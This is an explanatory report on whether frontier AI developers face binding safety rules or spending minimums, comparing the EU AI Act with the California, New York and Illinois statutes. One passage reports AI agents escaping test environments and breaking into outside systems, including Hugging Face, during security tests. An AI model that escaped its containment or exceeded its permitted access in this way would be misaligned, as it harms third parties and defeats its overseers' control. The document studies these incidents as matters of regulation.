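# Binding safety rules and minimum safety spending for frontier AI developers

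## The claim and the kinds of rule that would answer it

Frontier developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and operate other computer programs, and the same abilities can help someone break into a network or build a weapon. Governments have begun to write laws specifically for these companies. One criticism of the result is that frontier developers face no binding safety regulation and that no law requires them to spend a minimum amount on safety.

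Both parts of the claim go back to October 2023, a week before the first international summit on AI safety. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. It also said that AI had no governance framework comparable to those for medicines, finance or nuclear energy. That was a fair description at the time. Insurance Journal's report on the paper, *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers*, noted that no broad AI safety regulation existed and that European lawmakers still disagreed over parts of their bill. In the same report, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, a co-author of the paper, complained that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies do. The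 European Union passed its AI Act in May 2024. That same month the paper appeared in the journal *Science* as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), with softer wording on law. It called AI governance "far less developed" than that of other technologies and described the existing measures as often voluntary, but kept the request for a third of the budget. Since then, three American states have enacted laws on frontier safety.

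The claim about regulation and the claim about spending need separate answers, because a statute can require a developer to reduce a risk without setting how much it must spend, and could also set a sum without requiring any particular result. Whether regulation binds a company is a matter of degree, since it depends on where the company operates, the date and who enforces the law. Whether a law sets a minimum for safety spending can mostly be settled by reading the text, although failing to find such a figure doesn't prove that none exists.

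### What makes a rule binding

A binding obligation is a duty set by law whose breach a public authority or court can sanction. Four questions test for one:

1. Is there a duty in law?
2. Does it reach this developer?
3. Can an authority detect a breach?
4. Can an authority or court impose a sanction?

A rule that fails any of these may still influence a company, but it does not bind it.

Because the question is about a legal duty, voluntary promises don't answer it. Most large developers have a safety framework, a document that sets out which severe risks the company tests for, what level of risk makes it act, and what it then does. Unless a statute requires the company to follow its framework, the company can rewrite it. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accuses each of the three leading developers of walking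 back or working around its own commitments within two years. ARI campaigns for regulation, and the companies might describe the changes differently, but no external standard prevented those changes.

Compulsion without a published rule is harder to classify. ARI (2026) reports that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. A company in that position is constrained, but it cannot look up what it must do, and outsiders cannot tell what would put it in breach. Such intervention counts as pressure unless the government can point to a legal duty behind it.

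Whom a rule binds depends partly on size and location, and partly on dates. New York's law on frontier models takes effect in January 2027, as Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie points out, so at the end of 2026 it has been enacted but does not yet bind anyone.

When rules fail unnoticed, it is most often because outsiders cannot tell who is breaking them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group at the request of the state's governor, warns of this problem based on an earlier AI rule in New York. When companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, the result can be widespread "null compliance", in which a company publishes nothing and an outsider cannot tell whether it is exempt or in breach. The report also cites evidence that many people do not report even when reporting is mandatory, for instance on adverse reactions to vaccines. One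 remedy is an independent audit, in which an outside body checks whether a developer does what its framework or the law requires. Another is protection for employees who report a breach.

An authority's power to sanction depends on how a rule is worded as well as on the size of the fine. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a broad principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a specific rule that prescribes a test protocol. An authority can enforce the specific rule more easily, since it can point to the step the company skipped. But specific rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles, under close supervision, and adding more rules as regulators learn. This advice assumes that developers know more about safety practice than regulators do. If it were followed,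 a regulator would have more trouble proving a breach in the early years.

A rule can be binding without being demanding. If a statute fines a company for failing to publish a safety plan, the duty to publish is binding even if the plan contains little. ARI acknowledges the laws of California, New York and Illinois but objects that "no law on the books" requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This objection is about what the laws require, so it is narrower than the claim that no binding regulation exists. It is still too broad if it extends beyond the United States, because the European AI Act obliges providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

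### Five kinds of rule

Rules for frontier developers differ in what they make a company do. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of rule | Example | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish your plan for testing and reducing severe risks before each release. | A missing or false plan |
| Conduct | Test each model for help with biological weapons, and take reasonable steps to reduce any risk you find. | Releasing a model with a known risk left as it was |
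| Approval | Release no new model until the safety authority agrees in writing. | Releasing without consent |
| Reporting | Notify the authority within 72 hours if one of your models breaks into an outside computer system. | A late or missing notice |
| Expenditure | Spend at least 10 per cent of your yearly AI research budget on safety. | Accounts that show 9 per cent |

Policy writers have already considered most of these kinds of rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a range that runs from disclosure to the kind of oversight that nuclear plants face: site licences, continuous inspection and compulsory training for operators. Between the two they place written risk protocols, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and independent safety auditors for the riskiest decisions. None of their examples sets an amount to be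 spent on safety. Bengio and colleagues (2023) list what regulators should require, including registration of frontier systems, incident reports and access for testing before release, and say governments should be ready to license exceptionally capable systems. They do not include the one-third share among these requirements, but appeal to companies and funders to commit to it.

A company can comply with the other rules while spending far less than a minimum spending rule requires. Suppose a company named Larkfield spends $2 billion a year on AI research and releases one new model. It pays $300,000 for staff to write and publish a safety plan. It pays $2 million for outside specialists to test whether the model helps with biological weapons and for engineers to add a filter that blocks the few bad answers they find. Its application to the safety authority costs $500,000 in legal and technical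 work, and the authority approves the release. The model later breaks into another firm's server during a test, and Larkfield files its notice within two days, at a cost of $200,000. Larkfield has then complied with the disclosure, conduct, approval and reporting rules for $3 million, or 0.15 per cent of its research budget, but is $197 million short of the $200 million that the spending rule requires.

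Now suppose Larkfield spends $400 million, a fifth of its budget and twice the legal minimum, on long-term research into how models reach their answers. It publishes no plan. Its own staff find that the new model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen, and the company releases it anyway without asking anyone. It also doesn't disclose the break-in. Larkfield has met the spending rule but broken every other rule in the table.

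Whether Larkfield can comply cheaply depends on how demanding the rules are. If the tests had revealed a serious danger, a strict authority could have made Larkfield rebuild or shelve the model, at a cost far above $3 million. The cost would then depend on the risk, and the law would not need to set an amount. Cheap compliance is not always a defect, since a model with weak abilities in biology may cost little to test and need no repair. A spending rule is based on a different judgement, that developers underinvest in safety regardless of what any single model turns out to do.

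### Why laws count compute and revenue

To apply any of these rules, a law has to specify which companies it covers. Most laws do this with a threshold, a fixed value against which some quantity is compared. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* illustrates this long-standing practice with American banks, which face closer supervision if they have $250 billion or more in assets. For AI, the usual quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model.

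Heim and Koessler illustrate the scale of training compute with the Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in European law, would occupy roughly 1,000 chips for a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that American proposals favour, would occupy 10,000. Only well-funded organisations train models at that scale, so a compute threshold exempts universities and small firms.

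Compute has other practical merits. More of it tends to produce more capable models, a measured pattern that researchers call scaling laws. A developer can estimate how much it will use before training starts, in time to prepare for legal duties. Cloud providers can check the amount from outside, which helps with detection. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would track the real concern more closely, but developers cannot test for those abilities before they train the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a threshold would give developers a reason not to look for them.

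Even the defenders of compute treat it as a rough measure. Heim and Koessler want to use it as a first filter, after which regulators would examine the model itself. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that cost and compute may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies able to evaluate AI systems well, and that a duty as light as registration does little harm if it applies to a harmless model.

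The most serious gap in training thresholds is that they leave out the computing power a model uses to answer questions. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it replies, and its results improve when it has more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that month. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the European Act, a revoked American executive order and Britain's non-statutory approach, and finds that none of them imposes a duty based on the computing power a model uses after training. He suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another that works longer on each answer. These numbers are illustrative,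 but a gap of that size would put a very capable model well under every current threshold.

Training compute has also become harder to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the main training run, because later refinement usually added about 1 per cent. A year later Ball and Ramakrishnan cited industry estimates that put refinement's share at 10 to 20 per cent, and many observers expected it to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that a statute would have to settle, such as whether to count failed runs and the computing used to produce artificial training data. Two states could answer differently, so that one state's law covered a model and the other's did not. The effect of any fixed threshold also changes over time. Training runs have grown about fourfold a year, which brings more models over the threshold, while better algorithms let developers achieve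 more below it.

Revenue thresholds address a different concern, the burden on small firms, by exempting start-ups that cannot afford a compliance department. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against generic measures of company size. Small companies can build influential models, as DeepSeek did in China, and a large corporation in another industry may cross the threshold while only experimenting with AI. Revenue also lags behind risk, because a company can train a powerful model before it sells anything. A law that applies only to developers above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold exempts any developer that falls below either one.

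Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to look instead at what a company spends on AI. Their sample clause covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose models, and they count five to ten American firms at the frontier. They worry that a company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat linked firms as one. They also worry that if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a spending threshold would miss the companies that make them, and they admit that they have no very good answer to this.

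Their $1 billion figure is also easy to misread. It determines which companies the law covers but doesn't set how much of the money must go to safety. A dollar figure in a statute is evidence of a spending floor, a legal minimum for safety spending, only if it is part of the duty itself.

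## The European Union: a legal duty to assess and reduce risk

The European Union regulates AI through one general law, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. The chapter's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the Union's executive body, gained the power to enforce them a year later.

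### One model's path through the Act

Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, is about to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to sell access to it in Europe. The Act calls such a company a provider. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers, treats a model as general-purpose if its training takes more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video, according to *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe. Larkfield's model will take 300 times that much compute to train.

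The stricter duties apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists two ways a model can enter this category. One is to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. Larkfield's model will therefore fall into the category before anyone has tested its capabilities.

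The other route is for the Commission to designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its training data and its reach among business users. Designation partly solves the problem that training thresholds can miss models such as OpenAI's o1-mini. The Commission can also change the threshold through secondary legislation, without reopening the Act.

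Larkfield must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, under the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the deadline can pass before the model exists. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the company may contest the classification if it can show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The company bears the burden of proof.

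Some duties apply to every general-purpose model, with or without systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider to keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and to give it to the authorities on request. The provider must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Providers that release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Larkfield could meet all these requirements without making its model any safer.

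Article 55 adds the safety duties. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model cause harm;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level that may stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
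- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The Act's duty to mitigate risk goes further than a duty to disclose it. In the previous section, Larkfield's staff found that a new model gave useful advice on growing a pathogen, and the company released it anyway. If that model had systemic risk and Larkfield sold it in Europe, the release would be hard to reconcile with Article 55, even if Larkfield had published every finding. However, the Act lets the provider decide whether to release a model without asking permission, and the Commission can intervene afterwards.

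A search of Articles 51, 53 and 55 of the Act, and of the recitals to the 2026 law that amended it, found no amount or share that a developer must spend on safety. Larkfield's costs depend on what problems its tests reveal and how much work it takes to fix them.

### How the Code of Practice fills in the steps

Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The Union addresses these questions in a Code of Practice, which was published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies and other groups. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes its separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is meant only for providers of models with systemic risk.

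A company that follows the chapter starts with a safety framework, which it must send to the AI Office. It then identifies the risks its model could pose. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. For each risk, the company gathers evidence from tests, models of how harm might occur, and experience with similar systems.

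The company compares the results with the risk tiers in its own framework. Larkfield might decide, for example, that a model reaches its danger tier in biology if 20 per cent of untrained volunteers complete a difficult simulated laboratory task with the model's help, compared with 5 per cent without it. The Code calls for a safety margin because tests can underestimate what a model can do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable by Larkfield's own criteria, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. Before release, it sends the AI Office a model report with its evidence and its reasons for going ahead. It must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. After release, it keeps monitoring the model.

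Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by Article 55 and must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the Code and explain the gaps, and warns it to expect more requests for information. The legal advantage of signing is modest. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, states in its recitals that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a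 presumption of compliance. A formal European standard would create one. The Commission can therefore still find a signatory in breach, although it would have to explain why a method it had assessed as adequate was not enough.

Even officials do not always distinguish the Act's requirements from the Code's. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told reporters in Lisbon that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use outside experts for testing. That requirement comes from the Code. Article 55 of the Act requires adversarial testing but does not mention outsiders, so a company such as Meta could argue that testing by its own staff is adequate.

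### What the Commission can compel

The Commission alone enforces these duties. National authorities supervise many other uses of AI but have no power over the providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office therefore needs enough technical staff to check the work of the largest AI companies. The Omnibus recitals call on the Commission to give the Office adequate staff, money and equipment, but leave the amount to be set in the ordinary budget.

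Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* sets out how a case can escalate. Suppose the AI Office doubts Larkfield's biology tests. Under Article 91, it can demand the documents and other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and ask for access through a programming interface or to the source code. It can then order Larkfield to comply with a duty or reduce a risk. In a serious case, it can restrict the model's availability in Europe or have it withdrawn. Larkfield can also face a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties, ignoring a request or giving misleading answers. Businesses that build products on Larkfield's model can also lodge a complaint, which may give the Office grounds to open an inquiry.

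Since August, these powers have given the Commission a legal basis for demanding access to models. In May 2026 it still depended on invitations, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts. OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not secured access to a comparable model, Mythos. Even with these powers, a company can dispute what the Commission needs to see, and the Office needs people who can use what it gets.

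### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026. Mondaq divides them into two groups. In the first, on safety and security, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about protection, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training material and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies.

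The size of the second group suggests that companies can easily neglect a published duty while nobody can punish them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found similar "null compliance" with an earlier AI rule in New York. But some of the 30 may have done nothing wrong, because the Act gives models on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. Frontier developers benefit less from this grace period than others because they replace their models often.

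Two sets of incidents that summer made the safety questions more specific. In July OpenAI disclosed that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that they exploited a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal software. Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. A testing partner had set up the exercise wrongly and left the models with real internet access. Both companies briefed the Commission before going public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

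The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its August requests. In mid-October Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had begun to enforce the rules, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were under scrutiny over the hacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarized the Euronews report, said that the two companies had volunteered documents but the Office had found them insufficient.

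On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe and which models were responsible. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Office also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since then, and whether new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen confirmed to reporters that both companies had filed incident reports. According to ECO, she also said that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A company cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed, so detection is a weak point even where the duty to report is clear.

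The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people saying the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. A request for information comes before formal proceedings and does not imply a breach, though some outlets had already described the October requests as an investigation. The Commission had not fined either company at that point.

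### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers have already questioned whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, because the hacks happened during tests and the Act regulates models on the market. Any case over the incidents will have to address this objection. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Act's article on scope contains the same exclusion, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

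Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who offers a compromise reading. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act begins to apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the Union market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading spares ordinary research, but nothing in the definition makes a model's legal status depend on whether it has escaped. A company would also learn that the Act covered its test only after the test had gone wrong, too late for a risk assessment.

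The Commission could make a firmer argument from Article 55 itself, which obliges providers to mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models with systemic risk, so they are providers under the Act. Some of Bloomberg's sources similarly say that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The companies could reply that the duty covers only general-purpose models, and that an unreleased model is not yet one under the Act. The answer might then depend on which model was involved, because a model already on sale remains a released model when its developer tests it again.

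A company may use a new model on its own software or research long before it offers the model to customers. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but it does not cover models with systemic risk. This passage draws on a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but does not itself impose duties. If courts follow it, a developer could not keep its most capable model outside the Act merely by reserving it for staff. Whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested and is not yet in service would remain in dispute.

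### Whether "mitigate" is a standard anyone can enforce

Even where the Act clearly applies, Article 55 doesn't specify how far a provider must reduce a risk. It requires evaluation protocols and tools to reflect the state of the art but sets no comparable standard for mitigation. The Code leaves each company to define its own risk tiers and decide how much risk it will accept.

Larkfield's biology threshold shows where this causes trouble. Suppose 25 per cent of the volunteers complete the task with the new model's help. Larkfield promised to act at 20 per cent, so if it releases the model without further safeguards, the Commission has a simple case because the company has ignored its own criteria. The case is almost as simple if Larkfield never ran the test, or ran one so poor that no competent evaluator would accept it.

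Now suppose the result is 17 per cent. The model has more than tripled the volunteers' success rate, but Larkfield's framework still permits the release after allowing for the company's safety margin. To show a breach, the Commission would have to argue that the threshold itself is too high. If most other developers add safeguards at 10 per cent, Larkfield would have to explain why it does not. The Commission could also run its own tests on the model and order a specific safeguard, which Larkfield would have to obey or challenge in court. It is much harder to argue that the threshold is too high if every developer sets it at 20 per cent, or if they all move to 30 in the same year. The Commission could not then rely on comparison with other companies and would need its own view of how much risk is acceptable.

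The Commission can thus enforce the duty to mitigate risk against a company that does nothing, tests badly or breaks its own rules. It can enforce the duty against a company that carefully follows a lax framework only if it is willing to set an acceptable level of risk and defend that level in court. The Commission has the powers to supervise companies closely, which Schuett and colleagues recommend alongside broad principles, but in the first four months it has used only the mildest of those powers.

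Critics who find the regime too weak focus on this dependence on the companies. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, the AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, objected that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the Union to be able to verify claims about compute and test results, and they ask the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. Arab48 reports that Virkkunen considers the Union's existing tools sufficient and says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The tools do exist on paper, since Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model directly. The critics' complaint therefore applies more to the regulator's capacity and willingness to use its powers than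 to the text of the law. The regulator has not yet answered that complaint, since it learns of incidents from newspapers.

Virkkunen has also taken a stricter position than the Act. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she argued that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, and warned that competition may push companies to release products they have not tested enough. Article 55 contains no such ban, so a provider may release a model with dangerous abilities if it has reduced the risk, for instance by refusing certain requests or limiting access.

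The objection that the regime is too burdensome comes mainly from the United States. Kaplan's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis, as the example of outside evaluators shows, but it is an argument against signing the Code and does not affect the duties in Article 55. President Donald Trump has accused the Union of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen that dispute. The threshold in Article 51 applies regardless of nationality, and a French company has signed the same Code. In practice, the burden falls mostly on American firms because most frontier developers are American.

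The European Parliament and Council have accepted part of the complaint about burden, but for systems the Act classes as high-risk rather than for frontier models. They acknowledge in the Omnibus that compliance for these systems had turned out "heavier than expected", and they postponed the main duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The Omnibus kept the wording of the classification rule in Article 51 and the general duties in Article 53, and none of its 47 recitals describes a change to the safety duties in Article 55. The main legal change for frontier models is that the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act and give it general validity across the Union. The Commission can therefore no longer use that power to extend the Code's detailed steps to a company that declines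 to sign.

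## California, New York and Illinois: published safety frameworks and audits

The European Union requires developers to reduce risk but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. California, New York and Illinois leave even more to the developer. They require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but none of them adds a separate duty to reduce risk. California's SB 53 (Senate Bill 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although two of SB 315's main duties start a year later. New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording, so most of what SB 53 requires will apply in all three states.

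### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws. That is ten times the European threshold. Larkfield's model from the previous section, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, is therefore presumed to have systemic risk in Europe but is not a frontier model in California.

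Suppose Larkfield's next model takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP in its main training run and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers. SB 53 counts both stages, so the law applies to the total of 1.1 × 10^26. All three states adopted the same definition of compute, which includes later refinement, although Ball and Ramakrishnan had worried that two states might count it differently. None of the three laws specifies how to count failed runs or the compute used to produce artificial training data.

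Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers need a safety framework. Suppose a start-up called Osier has raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing yet, and it trains a model as powerful as Larkfield's. Osier must publish a short report on the model, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblower protections, but it doesn't have to publish or follow a safety framework.

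Osier's duties are also harder to enforce. The civil penalty clauses in SB 53 and in the New York and Illinois laws name only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to publish a required report faces no penalty unless another law provides one. Much of what these laws require of smaller developers may therefore not be binding by the test in the first section.

The laws concern only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

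- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition is much narrower than Europe's definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. If a model leaked the medical records of a million people, the leak would probably not qualify unless it caused more than $1 billion in property damage.

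A search of the texts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 found no amount or share that a developer must spend on safety. The dollar figures in the three laws define which developers are covered and what counts as harm, or set fees and penalties.

### How a published promise becomes enforceable

Most large developers had safety frameworks before SB 53. The legislature acknowledged this in the law's findings but said that not all developers were reporting consistently enough to protect the public. The law therefore requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework.

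The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters. Four concern the decision to release or use a model: which capabilities would signal a catastrophic risk, what safeguards the company applies in response, how it reviews both before going ahead, and how it uses outside parties to check the results. Another three are security for unreleased models' weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned), the response to serious incidents, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The last three are internal governance, the use of recognised standards, and how the company revises the framework.

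In its framework, Larkfield promises safeguards for any model that reaches its danger tier in biology, which is a score of 20 per cent on the laboratory test with untrained volunteers. Its new model scores 25 per cent, and Larkfield releases it without the safeguards. Under a purely voluntary framework, the company would mainly have risked its reputation. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue it for failing to comply with its own framework and recover up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous or that anyone suffered harm, only that Larkfield didn't do what its framework said it would.

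If Larkfield had set the tier at 60 per cent, releasing the same model with the same score would have kept the company's promise and been lawful under SB 53. A vague framework could have a similar effect. If Larkfield writes only that senior staff "will consider appropriate safeguards", they can discuss safeguards for ten minutes and then release the model without any. In Europe, the Commission could still argue that either release breached the duty to mitigate risk, but California's Attorney General has no such duty to rely on.

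Under SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty if it fails to publish a "compliant" framework, so a framework that omits any of the ten required matters breaks the law. The Attorney General could also argue that a single bland sentence on one of them does not describe an approach. But the law doesn't specify how much detail is enough, so a company could answer that its approach is simple and the sentence describes it.

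Enforcing a company's own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. A breach of Larkfield's 20 per cent threshold would be easy to show, but its sentence about appropriate safeguards is so vague that it is almost impossible to breach. Publicity pushes companies to promise more, because customers, journalists and rival companies can compare frameworks and ask why one is so thin. SB 53 depends on that pressure outweighing companies' legal caution.

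### What happens when the developer rewrites its framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval for the change, and the law does not define what counts as an adequate justification.

Larkfield could therefore try raising its threshold after a test result exceeds it. Suppose the result on 1 March is 25 per cent. On 3 March Larkfield raises the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent, and on 4 March it releases the model without further safeguards. It publishes the revised framework and its reasons on 2 April, the last permitted day.

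The plan carries some legal risk. Larkfield's framework has to explain how the company makes changes, so if it promised board approval and the board never met, the company has broken its own rules. Its published reasons must not be false or misleading. The Attorney General might also argue that the old threshold still applied on 4 March because Larkfield had not yet published a new one, and the wording of SB 53 leaves this open. The company must also summarise its test results when it releases the model, so readers would see the 25 per cent a month before they saw the new threshold.

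SB 53 does not prevent Larkfield from making the change if it follows its own procedure and gives an honest reason, such as pressure from a competitor. The advocacy group ARI accuses some developers of walking back their commitments. SB 53 would have required those developers to publish and explain any material change to their frameworks, but it would not have stopped them from making it.

### Reports, internal use and whistleblowers

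Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. A company like Osier need only give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all of this in the system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model.

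SB 53 addresses unreleased models more directly than the European Act does. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's development, storage and use, and the framework must cover the risk that a model escapes oversight inside the company. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. California avoids part of the European dispute over models still in testing, but its law requires developers only to describe the risk, not to reduce it by a particular amount.

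The accuracy of all these documents depends largely on the company. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless it spoke in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 does not itself empower any state body to test a model, inspect a company's records or order a model off the market, all of which the European Commission can do.

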